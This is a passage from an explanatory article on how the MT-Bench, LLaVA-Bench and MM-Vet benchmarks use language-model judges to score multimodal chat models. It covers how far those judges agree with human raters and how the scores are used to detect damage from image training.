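# MT-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet as measures of chat quality and safety in multimodal models

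## How MT-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet grade a chat model

MT-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet are three small sets of open-ended questions for testing chat models, the language models behind conversational assistants. All three work in broadly the same way. A developer puts the questions to a model and passes its written replies to another language model, the judge, which gives each reply a number. The benchmark score is an average of those numbers or a ratio of two averages.

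Developers of multimodal models, which accept images as well as text and reply in text, use these scores to measure chat quality. Researchers who propose a new way of training such a model also cite the scores as evidence that the training preserved the model's alignment, or that a rival method harmed it. "Alignment" here means only how well a model's answers match what people prefer, which is how Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) use the word in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced MT-Bench. They acknowledge that their work concentrates on helpfulness and largely neglects safety.

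Whether the scores support such claims depends a good deal on how each benchmark produces them. The three grading procedures differ more than a reader might expect from seeing the scores side by side in a results table.

### Multimodal models and visual instruction tuning

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, roughly word fragments, and represents each token inside the network as a long list of numbers. To make the model accept pictures, a developer has to turn each picture into lists of numbers of the same length. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, did this with a simple design for a model called LLaVA. An image encoder, which they took ready-made from an earlier system called CLIP, converts the picture into a grid of features, Z. A single matrix, W, then converts those features into vectors, H, of the same length as the language model's own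 token vectors:

H = W · Z

The language model receives these image vectors along with the user's text and writes its reply as usual. For the language model, Liu and colleagues used Vicuna, a chat model that Zheng and colleagues had made by further training Meta's LLaMA on conversations.

Training took two stages. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on about 595,000 captioned pictures, so that it would convert the image features into a form that Vicuna can use. Then they trained both W and Vicuna, with the image encoder still fixed, on 158,000 examples that each contain an image, a request and a good reply. Training on such examples is called visual instruction tuning.

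Such examples were scarce, so Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's models, chiefly GPT-4, write them. The version of GPT-4 they used could not accept images, so they gave it captions of each photograph and the coordinates of boxes around the objects in it, and had it write as though it were looking at the picture. This produced 58,000 conversation examples, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to questions that require some reasoning. In LLaVA-Bench, the grader also gets text in place of the image.

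The second stage changes the language model's weights, so it can also change how the model answers questions without images. This is the reason to run MT-Bench, which is text-only, on a multimodal model.

### Why open-ended replies need a judge

A short program can grade many benchmarks well enough. On MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, it only has to check which letter the model chose. Zheng and colleagues argued that tests like this miss much of what people value in an assistant. To illustrate, they took an MMLU question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds and added an open-ended follow-up asking for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot, produced variations on "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B wrote three readable paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4,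 acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer and called it accurate.

Most people would probably prefer Vicuna's answer too, but part of it is backwards. It says that bond purchases raise the cost of mortgages and car loans, when they normally lower borrowing costs, and the judge's explanation doesn't mention the mistake. One example proves little, but Zheng and colleagues chose this one to introduce the method, and it shows that a judge can notice things that a letter-checking program cannot, but can also miss errors.

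Chat replies are hard to grade by matching text, because a request such as a travel blog post about Hawaii has many good answers and no single correct one. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues dismissed them as ineffective for such questions, without reporting a test. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Vet*, did test a related method, which searches replies for keywords. They took 138 questions from their benchmark that people could mark objectively, collected human marks between 0 and 1 for one system's replies, and compared those with automatic marks. The keyword program's marks differed from the human marks by 0.273 on average, compared with 0.042 for GPT-4's.

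A program that grades by keyword rejects correct answers phrased in unexpected words and accepts wrong answers that contain the expected ones. Human graders don't make either mistake very often, but they are expensive and too slow for a developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a model in a week. Using a language model as the judge is a compromise, and how closely its scores match human scores has to be measured.

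### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues described three ways to use a judge. In one, pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This works well when the answers are similar in quality, because the judge sees both. But it scales poorly, because comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 15 for 6 models and 1,770 for 60.

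Single-answer grading avoids that growth because the judge scores each answer on its own, so each new model adds only one more set of answers to grade. Zheng and colleagues warned that the judge may fail to separate two answers of nearly equal quality, and that scores may shift if someone changes the judge. A new judge has a fair chance of agreeing that answer A beats answer B, but there is less reason to expect it to match another judge's score of 7.

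The remaining option is to show the judge a reference answer, which can be combined with either of the other two. Zheng and colleagues introduced it after finding that GPT-4 could misgrade answers to a problem it was able to solve. In one problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. When asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280. When asked to compare two answers, $115 and $295, it calculated subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295, matching one of the answers it was judging.

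To see how common this was, they had GPT-4 judge answers to 10 math questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, and counted the cases in which it accepted a wrong answer as correct. With the ordinary prompt, it did so in 14 of 20 cases. When they told it to solve the problem itself before grading, the count fell to 6, and GPT-4 often repeated the error from the answer it was grading. When they had it solve the problem separately first and included that solution in the grading prompt as a reference answer, the count fell to 3. The drop is large, though the sample is tiny. The method is still limited because GPT-4 writes the reference answer itself, so on a problem it cannot solve, it will grade against a wrong answer.

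### MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 text-only questions. Zheng and colleagues wrote them by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, STEM knowledge, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. The model answers an opening request and then a follow-up in the same conversation.

The follow-ups distinguish the test from a list of 160 separate prompts. After writing the blog post about Hawaii, the model has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. After explaining how GDP, inflation and unemployment relate to one another, it has to explain again "like I'm five". In one of the math questions, the model has to find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, which is 0. It then has to find an x such that f(x) = 0, which it can answer with x = 2 if it got the first part right.

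Developers usually quote the score that GPT-4 gives when it grades each answer on its own. In the standard prompt, Zheng and colleagues ask GPT-4 to be impartial and to consider the answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 must first write a short explanation and then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format, so a program can extract the number.

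The single-answer prompt leaves much to the judge. It has no description of what deserves a 5 or an 8, no weights for the six qualities, and no notes on what a good answer to the particular question would contain. Creativity is listed alongside accuracy. The prompt also differs slightly from the one for pairwise comparison, which includes a warning against letting the length of an answer influence the verdict. The single-answer prompt has no such warning, and it names level of detail as something to reward.

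Zheng and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for grading with a reference answer, which suits questions with a checkable solution. It instructs the judge to consider only correctness and helpfulness instead of the six qualities. The judge must compare the reply with the reference answer and point out mistakes before giving a rating.

When the judge grades a follow-up, it receives the whole conversation. In the Hawaii question, for example, it can't tell whether the rewrite is faithful without seeing the original post. Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the two turns into two prompts, but GPT-4 had difficulty locating the assistant's earlier reply, and in one documented case it reached a wrong judgment because it referred to the wrong text. Putting the full dialogue into one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, greatly reduced the problem. Showing the judge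 both turns also ties the two marks together to some extent, since a model that writes a poor blog post has poor material to rewrite, and the judge sees that post while marking the second turn.

The score is the plain average of all the marks. With m₁ for the mark on the first turn of a question and m₂ for the mark on the second,

MT-Bench score = (sum of m₁ + m₂ over the 80 questions) / 160

The lowest possible score is therefore 1 and the highest is 10. Each category supplies 20 of the 160 marks, or one eighth. If a model averages 8 in every category and a change in training cuts its math average to 3, its overall score falls by only 0.625, to about 7.4. A model that averages 7 on opening turns and 6 on follow-ups gets the same 6.5 as one that averages 6.5 on both. Finding a specific kind of damage requires looking at the category and turn averages separately.

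In the published MT-Bench results, LLaMA-13B scored 2.61. Alpaca-13B, a LLaMA model with some training on instructions and replies, scored 4.53, and Vicuna-13B scored 6.39. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94, and GPT-4, which was also the judge, scored 8.99. LLaMA-13B and Alpaca-13B differ by only about one point on MMLU (47.0 and 48.1), so MT-Bench detects a difference between them that MMLU's exam questions barely show.

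Zheng and colleagues also trained one small Vicuna on only about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a data set with roughly 77 times as much text. The two models scored 5.95 and 6.00 on MT-Bench, but 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU. The researchers concluded that a small amount of good conversation quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, but adds little to its knowledge. They took GPT-4's preferences to approximate people's. Even if that is right, models with high MT-Bench scores can differ considerably in how much they know, and the researchers recommended using both kinds of test.

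### LLaVA-Bench

Liu and colleagues built LLaVA-Bench to measure how well a multimodal model follows instructions about images. It has two sets whose scores are not interchangeable, though authors do not always distinguish the sets carefully.

For the COCO set, Liu and colleagues randomly chose 30 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with captions. They used three questions per image, 90 in total. One is conversational, one asks for a detailed description, and one requires reasoning. In a copy of the data posted under the title *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, one photograph shows a luggage cart in a lobby. The first question asks where the cart is, the second asks for a description of the image, and the third asks what challenges the staff might face in handling the luggage. The questions were generated with the same GPT-4 procedure that produced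 LLaVA's training data. A model trained on that data is therefore already very familiar with this kind of request, so the set is better suited to comparing versions of LLaVA than to comparing LLaVA with other models.

The In-the-Wild set is the harder one. It has 60 questions about 24 images, which include indoor and outdoor scenes, memes, paintings and sketches. Liu and colleagues wrote a very detailed description of each image by hand. For a photograph of a meal at a ramen restaurant, they named the restaurant, noted that the chopsticks were still in their paper wrapper, and listed the side dishes from left to right. One question asks for the restaurant's name. Another image shows a full refrigerator, and the questions ask for the brand of the blueberry yogurt and whether there is any strawberry-flavored yogurt. LLaVA answered yes to the second question, though the refrigerator contained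 yogurt and strawberries only as separate items.

Grading then proceeds as follows.

1. The tested model receives the image and the question, and writes an answer.
2. GPT-4, in its text-only form, receives the question and the written description of the image (for the COCO set, the captions and box coordinates). It writes the reference answer.
3. GPT-4, again without the image, acts as judge. It receives the description, the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and rates both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.
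4. A program divides the average mark of the tested model by the average mark of the reference answers and reports the result as a percentage, the relative score.

Only the tested model receives the picture. Liu and colleagues treated the reference answer as an approximate upper bound because its writer works from an accurate description of the image and does not have to interpret the image itself. The judge reads the same description and can check only what it contains. In the refrigerator example, the description lists strawberries, a bottle of plain yogurt, a cup of blueberry yogurt and a third yogurt of unknown brand and flavor, so strictly speaking the judge cannot tell from it whether there is strawberry yogurt.

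The published code fills in details that the paper leaves out. The judging script, *eval gpt review bench*, uses the gpt-4-0314 release of GPT-4 as the judge. It sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0.2, and a comment beside that line reads "figure out which temperature is best for evaluation". The prompt contains the description, question, first answer, second answer and instructions, in that order. The script then reads two numbers from the first line of the judge's reply. If it cannot find exactly two, it records −1 for both answers.

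The exact ratio is in the scoring script, *summarize gpt review*. It averages the marks in each position over all the questions, rounds the two averages to three decimals, and divides the second by the first:

Relative score = 100 × (average mark of the tested model) / (average mark of the reference answers)

The reference answer has to come first in the prompt and the tested model's answer second, because the script always divides the second score by the first. It never repeats a judgment with the order reversed. The script also does not filter out the −1 marks, although a user can manually set it to skip particular questions. With averages of 9 and 6 over 60 questions, an unreadable reply on one typical question would lower the score only from 66.7 to 66.6, but frequent format errors by the judge would affect it more.

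The order of operations also matters. In an invented example with three questions, the reference answers receive marks of 4, 9 and 8, and the tested model receives 6 each time.

| | Reference answer | Tested model | Ratio for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 4 | 6 | 150% |
| Question 2 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Question 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Average | 7 | 6 | 97% |

The script divides the averages, 6 by 7, and reports 85.7. Averaging the ratios for each question instead would give 97.2 from the same marks. The script's method is more sensible because one weak reference answer cannot inflate the result as much. A relative score is not a percentage of correct answers, and it can exceed 100. It can rise because the tested model improved or because the judge marked the reference answers more harshly, and the published figure alone doesn't show which.

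With the full training data, LLaVA scored 85.1 on the COCO set, compared with 21.5 for the same design without instruction tuning. On the In-the-Wild set it scored 67.3, while two earlier multimodal models, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, scored 38.1 and 19.1. The overall score pools all the questions rather than averaging the three category scores. LLaVA's In-the-Wild category scores were 57.3 for conversation, 52.5 for description and 81.7 for reasoning, which average to 63.8. The higher pooled score implies that reasoning questions, LLaVA's best category, make up more than a third of the set.

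### MM-Vet

Yu and colleagues designed MM-Vet around the idea that hard tasks about images require several basic abilities at once. The six abilities are recognition, knowledge, reading text in images (optical character recognition, or OCR), spatial awareness, language generation and math. They labeled each question with the abilities it needs, which gave 16 combinations. One question, about an image of children working out sums at a blackboard, is what the girl on the right will write. To answer, a model has to recognize the girls, find the one on the right, read the sum and solve it.

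MM-Vet has 200 images and 218 questions. Yu and colleagues gathered 187 of the images from websites, with 205 questions, took ten more from an existing data set on visual common sense, and added three chest X-rays to cover medical knowledge. Every question has a reference answer, which MM-Vet calls the ground truth. Yu and colleagues wrote 155 of the answers for the web images themselves and found the other 50 on the internet. In LLaVA-Bench, by contrast, GPT-4 both writes the reference answers and grades against them.

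The correct answers range from a single word to a paragraph. Yu and colleagues mark them all with one few-shot prompt, which briefly explains the scale and then shows the judge seven graded examples. The judge then receives a table row with the question, the ground truth and the model's reply, and fills in the last cell with a mark from 0.0 (totally wrong) to 1.0 (totally right) in steps of 0.1. Special markers in the ground truth show whether a reply must contain all of the listed elements or any one of them.

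Five of the seven examples use the same question, "What is x in the equation?", whose ground truth requires both −1 and −5.

| Reply | Mark |
|---|---|
| x = 3 | 0.0 |
| x = −1 | 0.5 |
| x = −5 | 0.5 |
| x = −5 or 5 | 0.5 |
| x = −1 or x = −5 | 1.0 |

In the fourth row, the reply contains one correct value and one false one, and it gets the same score as the correct value alone. The example therefore implies that the judge should not deduct points for a wrong addition, at least in a case like this, though a teacher might well do so.

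The other two examples cover long answers about a meme that plays on the names of Iceland and Greenland, with a caption about having trust issues. A reply that explains the contrast between the names and the landscapes but leaves out the trust issues gets 0.4, and a reply that covers everything gets 1.0. Yu and colleagues chose the 0.4 by judgment rather than by a rule, and GPT-4 has to extrapolate from it to essays, jokes and medical images.

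The examples seem to help. Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with the same human marks used in the keyword comparison, and found an average error of 0.063 with no examples and 0.042 with all seven. The largest single improvement came from adding the partly correct account of the meme.

The total score is the average mark, times 100. If sᵢ is the mark for question i and N is the number of questions,

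S = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

If five questions receive marks of 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.0, the sum is 2.5 and the score is 50. The score for one ability uses the same formula over the questions that need it. If only the questions with marks of 0.5 and 0.0 involve math, the math score is 25. Most questions need more than one ability, so one mark counts toward several ability scores. A model that cannot read text in images will therefore lose points in math too, even if its arithmetic is good. On the full set, changing one answer from completely wrong to completely right adds a little under half a point to the total score.

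Yu and colleagues used the gpt-4-0613 release as judge. They set its temperature to 0, which should make its output as repeatable as possible, but the marks still varied from run to run, so they graded each set of replies five times and reported the average. They also host an online grader, *MM-Vet*, where developers can upload a file of replies and now use the newer gpt-4.1 as a free judge.

### The three procedures compared

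The three benchmarks differ in whether and when the judge explains its scores. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence a score only if it comes first. In MT-Bench, the judge explains its reasoning before giving a rating. In LLaVA-Bench, it gives both scores on the first line and explains them afterwards. In MM-Vet, the judge is told to give only a number.

The tests also reward different things, which seems to affect the results a lot. On LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), LLaVA scored 67.3 and OpenFlamingo 19.1. On MM-Vet the gap nearly disappears. Yu and colleagues reported 24.8 for OpenFlamingo, 23.8 for the smaller LLaVA model and 26.4 for the larger. The model versions may differ between the two tests, and the questions certainly do, but the grading is probably part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues observed that OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 tended to describe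 the image briefly instead of properly answering the request. A judge instructed to reward helpfulness and detail will mark that down heavily, while one that checks for the elements of a known answer will often penalize it much less. "Chat quality" on LLaVA-Bench therefore includes the manner of answering, while on MM-Vet it is closer to getting the content right.

The table shows what the model and the judge receive in each test. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet include images, but the judge does not receive them. MT-Bench has no images, so a multimodal model's score on it reflects only how the model handles text.

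| Test | What the tested model receives | What it asks for | What the judge receives | What the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Text only: 80 questions of two turns each | Writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding and two kinds of knowledge, each with a follow-up | The conversation, plus a GPT-4 reference answer where the reference prompt applies | Average of 160 marks, from 1 to 10 |
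| LLaVA-Bench (COCO) | 30 photographs, 90 questions | Conversation, detailed description, reasoning | Captions and object boxes, the question, a GPT-4 reference answer and the model's answer | Relative score, in percent of the reference answers' average mark |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 24 varied images, 60 questions | The same kinds of request on harder images | A hand-written description, the question, a GPT-4 reference answer and the model's answer | Relative score, calculated in the same way |
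| MM-Vet | 200 images, 218 questions | Tasks that need one or more of six abilities, in 16 combinations | Seven graded examples, the question, the ground truth and the model's answer | Average mark from 0 to 1, times 100, in total and for each ability |

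## The case that a model judge can stand in for human raters

Human raters disagree with one another, so a judge can't be expected to match all of them. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared how often GPT-4 agrees with a human rater with how often two human raters agree. If GPT-4 picks the same answer as a human rater about as often as another human would, a developer loses little by using GPT-4 and avoids the delay and expense of human ratings.

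A model judge saves money and time on human raters. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 for 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. At that rate, comparing one new model with six existing ones on all 80 MT-Bench questions would cost about $480 and take almost 14 hours, with a single vote on each comparison. A developer would have to pay this again for every new version of the model.

### The agreement study

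Six models answered the MT-Bench questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 then judged every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. If its two verdicts conflicted, Zheng and colleagues counted the result as a tie.

The human raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. They saw two anonymous answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. Their instructions were close to GPT-4's, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions, such as those on math and reasoning, they could see a reference solution.

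In this study, agreement between two types of rater is the probability that two randomly selected raters, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly selected question. For agreement among humans, the two raters must be different people. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement both with all votes and with only the cases in which both raters picked a winner.

| Who is compared | First turn, ties counted | First turn, no ties | Second turn, ties counted | Second turn, no ties |
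|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise comparison) and a human | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer grading) and a human | 60% | 85% | 59% | 84% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

On first turns, pairwise GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, whether or not ties were counted. On second turns with ties counted, its agreement rate with people was one percentage point below the rate between people.

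The researchers repeated the comparison on 3,000 votes sampled from Chatbot Arena, their website where anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes came from 2,114 IP addresses and covered nine models. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. This data set has no figure for agreement among humans, but the result shows that the method also works on questions written by ordinary users. In both data sets, the models' average win rates under GPT-4 were close to those under human raters, which matters more for ranking models than any single verdict.

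When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues also showed them its explanation. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This evidence is hard to weigh, because a fluent argument can persuade people whether or not it is right.

### Why ties make such a difference

Leaving out ties removes most of the hard cases. On first turns, Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's pairwise verdict with a human vote in 1,343 cases. Both picked a winner in 859, and at least one called a tie in the other 484. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human agreed in only about a third of those 484. Pairs of humans agreed in a little over a quarter of such cases. GPT-4 and people usually agree on which answer is better when both pick a winner, but they often disagree on whether either answer is better.

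Chance explains only part of the gap. Random verdicts would match half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. With two options, 85% agreement is 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while 66% with three options is only about halfway.

The figure without ties also makes weak judges look better than they are. On the Arena votes, GPT-3.5 reached 83% and Claude 84%, close to GPT-4's 87%, although both were much more likely to reverse their verdict when the order of the answers changed. Those reversals count as ties, so they are excluded from the calculation, which left 1,475 comparisons for Claude and 1,944 for GPT-4. With ties counted, Claude fell to 53% and GPT-4 to 64%.

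The published MT-Bench score comes from single-answer grading. To compare this method with human judgments, the researchers treated the answer with the higher mark as the winner. With ties counted, GPT-4's verdicts agreed with people 60% of the time on first turns and 59% on second turns, while people agreed with each other 63% and 67% of the time. The claim that GPT-4 matches human agreement is therefore weaker for this kind of grading.

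### Can a judge agree with people more than people do?

It may seem odd that GPT-4 could agree with humans 85% of the time when humans agree with each other only 81% of the time. There is nothing strange about it, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 has better judgment than a person. Suppose that nine people in ten prefer answer A on every question. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability

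0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a judge that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 90% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree with each other 82% of the time. A judge can therefore exceed the human agreement rate just by predicting which answer most people prefer.

Zheng and colleagues recognized this and calculated a ceiling, the rate at which individual raters agree with the majority of raters. On first turns it was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% without ties is 5 points below the ceiling, and its 66% with ties is 15 points below. The ceilings are somewhat too high, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. Even so, GPT-4 had more room for improvement than one would think from comparing its 85% with the 81% agreement between human raters.

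### Close comparisons

The overall agreement figure averages easy comparisons, such as LLaMA-13B against GPT-4, with much harder ones. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, again without ties, it rose from about 70% for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. If half the votes came from pairs at 70% and half from pairs at 100%, the average would be 85%, so the same judge could get a much lower figure on a set of evenly matched models.

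Papers that cite MT-Bench usually compare evenly matched models, such as one model before and after a change in training. For these comparisons, the 70% agreement rate is a better guide than the 85% rate. At 70%, the judge and a human pick different winners in three of every ten cases where both pick a winner.

People probably disagree more about close pairs too. Zheng and colleagues don't break down human agreement in the same way, so the judge's 70% may be no worse than a second person's. Random disagreements also tend to cancel out over many questions. But if the judge consistently prefers longer answers, for example, and one model writes longer answers, adding questions won't remove that bias. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements favour one of the two models, and such a bias could decide a close comparison.

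### Human checks on image benchmarks

MM-Vet's judge was easier to check because Yu and colleagues used questions with objective answers. GPT-4's marks were off by only 0.042 on average, but other judges did much worse with the same prompt: Claude 3 Opus was off by 0.137, Gemini Pro by 0.144 and GPT-3.5 by 0.178. The largest LLaMA-2 model, at 0.316, was worse than keyword matching. Averaging GPT-4 with other judges increased the error. The good result therefore applies to one release of GPT-4, and a different judge needs its own check.

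The test also left out the 80 questions that people could not mark objectively, where a judge has the most discretion. All the replies came from MM-ReAct, a system that uses GPT-4 to operate image-reading tools, so GPT-4 was grading text it had helped produce. The average error of 0.042 also doesn't show whether the grades were too high or too low. If the errors cancel out, the total score is almost exact, but if they all go the same way, it is off by about four points out of 100.

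*VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is probably the most relevant early study for open-ended questions about images. It collected 592 requests and had crowdworkers describe each image with the details needed for that request. For a request about wheelchair access to a shop, for example, the description mentioned ramps and obstacles. A text-only GPT-4 then read the description and the request, and chose between two answers. LLaVA-Bench is similar, but its judge scores the answers instead of choosing between them.

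Five crowdworkers voted on each of 690 pairs of answers and could not declare a tie. All five agreed on 336 pairs, four on 200, and three on 154. On the unanimous pairs, GPT-4 gave the same verdict as the workers 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the best of the older automatic measures and 60% for picking the longer answer. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can recognize a clear winner from a written description. But the 93% applies only to the unanimous pairs, which are about half of the set. Over all 690 pairs, the vote counts imply that two randomly chosen workers agreed about 75% of the time.

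Bitton and colleagues also report that GPT-4 and the crowdworkers ranked seven systems in the same order, counting the reference answers as one system, although the GPT-4 leaderboard in their paper differs in swapping mPLUG-Owl and LlamaAdapter-v2. The win rates match less well. Against reference answers that GPT-4 had written and people had verified, LLaVA won 26% of the time with human raters but 19% with GPT-4 as judge. MiniGPT-4 won 15% and 3%, respectively. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may prefer text like its own. LLaVA-Bench divides a model's marks by those of a GPT-4 answer, so such a preference would lower LLaVA-Bench scores but might not change the ranking.

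In *MLLM-Bench*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, giving it the image and up to three written criteria for each question. Four undergraduates judged the same 252 comparisons. The judge agreed with individual students between 76.9% and 86.6% of the time, and with their majority verdict 88.0% of the time. Ge and colleagues conclude that this equals the agreement among the students, but they report that agreement inconsistently, first as a range of 80% to 88% and then with a lowest value of 69%. They also chose a strong, a middling and a weak model to compare with LLaVA-1.5, so some of the comparisons were probably easy to judge.

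LLaVA-Bench has much less support of this kind. In the main text of their paper, Liu and colleagues report no comparison between GPT-4's marks and human marks. They had GPT-4 grade one set of LLaVA's answers three times, and the relative score was 66.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3. This shows that GPT-4 grades consistently, but not that it grades correctly.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) provide a partial outside check in *Prometheus-Vision*, which introduces a judge model that can see images. They wrote a separate scoring guide for each of 15 LLaVA-Bench questions and had nine people mark answers from 1 to 5. They describe the correlation between GPT-4's marks and the human marks as high. For their own judge, they report a correlation with the human marks of 0.786 in one place and 0.639 in another. Either figure would be respectable, but the test used new scoring guides and a different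 scale, and did not divide by a reference answer's marks, so it does not validate the relative score that developers report. The best argument for that score is indirect and rests on GPT-4's good performance in similar tests such as VisIT-Bench.

### Agreement with current judges

Developers have replaced GPT-4 with newer judges, and recent studies generally find that these also agree with human opinion on text. In *COMPREHEND* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini's scores for faithfulness and informativeness correlated with individual human scores more closely than the humans' scores correlated with each other. The human scores are a little uncertain because the researchers used an AI tool, Claude Code, to identify low-quality workers, which could have removed some people who disagreed with language models. *AISE-Bench* (2026) controls for length by using 173 pairs of similarly long answers to academic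 questions. Scores derived from Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts had a correlation of 0.81 with human preferences, so the agreement cannot be due only to a shared preference for long answers.

The results in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language test, are more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini agreed with individual humans at coefficients of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.69 for one pair of humans. The three judges agreed with each other much more, at 0.79 to 0.86. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude agreed on 95% of the Arena comparisons without ties. Developers sometimes use a second judge to confirm the first, but two judges may agree because they share habits that people don't have.

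Model judges agree less with human raters on tasks that need expertise. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their Cohen's kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it corrects for the high percentage a judge can get by favouring whichever option usually wins. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which tests how models clarify scientific problems, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached kappas of 0.47 to 0.70 on the two main measures. They did worst on the measures that also divided the human raters most.

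A judge can also fail for specific reasons. On an image-safety test, *Are Vision-Language Models Safe in the Wild?* (2025), o4-mini agreed with a human annotator 97% of the time on whether a model had completed a task. GPT-4.1 mini agreed only 62% of the time, mainly because it counted refusals such as "I can't assist" as completed tasks. The older GPT-4o mini agreed 93% of the time, so a newer judge is not always more reliable. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for text work had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human scores. For visual work the correlation was −0.26, which on 24 items is compatible with no relationship.

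Some validation studies are weaker tests of the judge than they seem. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-5 mini and four human annotators on questions about images, but the annotators rated how appropriate the judge's verdicts were instead of marking the answers independently. People who see a verdict first may well accept one they would not have given themselves.

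The most careful recent test is less favourable to the judges. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies unfairly compare the judge with the average or median of several human ratings, but compare humans with one another individually. A median is less erratic than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. The paper instead compares each human with the median of the other humans, using three sets of human ratings that cover code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. In all three, the best judge from the original study fell below the human baseline.

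They also examined the items that people disagreed about most, where judges sometimes seem to outperform humans. These items were selected because their raters gave conflicting marks, so those raters necessarily agree poorly on them. A judge whose marks played no part in the selection therefore has an advantage. When He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place on the code summaries, that person showed the same apparent lead over the other raters that GPT-4 Turbo had shown for content.

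This criticism applies to the 88.0% in MLLM-Bench, which measures agreement with a majority, but not to the 85% and 81% from MT-Bench, because Zheng and colleagues compared individuals in both cases. Software tasks may also differ from chat. But He and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as well, and found no consistent improvement over the original judges, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will agree with people more often.

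## The case for using the scores to detect damage from image training

A developer who trusts the judge can also use it to compare a model with an earlier version. Some researchers do this with MT-Bench to find out what a language model loses when it is trained on images. Most examples in visual instruction tuning are fairly simple questions about what a picture shows. A chat model also has to write, summarize, reason and code, and it may get worse at these tasks while it trains on pictures. Multiple-choice tests about images can't show the loss because they don't involve this kind of work, so on this view a developer needs open-ended requests and a judge to detect it.

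*Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* (Li, Lin and Pei, 2024) makes this case in detail. It tested LLaVA-1.5-13B, which uses Vicuna-1.5-13B as its language model. On MT-Bench, Vicuna scored 6.57 and LLaVA scored 5.99, lower than the 6.17 of a Vicuna about half the size of either. The LLaVA built on that smaller Vicuna scored 5.87. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, the 13B Vicuna scored 81.4 and the 13B LLaVA scored 79.3.

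LLaVA-1.5's training data fits this explanation. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (Jing, Fei and Lu, 2025) reports that, of roughly 630,000 items, about 244,000 call for a single word or phrase and another 50,000 are multiple-choice. Only 40,000 are conversations without images. LLaVA's developers included those to protect its text ability, but the score still fell.

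Li and colleagues report only overall scores, so their result is evidence of damage but doesn't show what kind. LLaVA could have lost about half a mark on every answer, or more than four and a half marks per answer in only one category.

### Building a remedy from image questions

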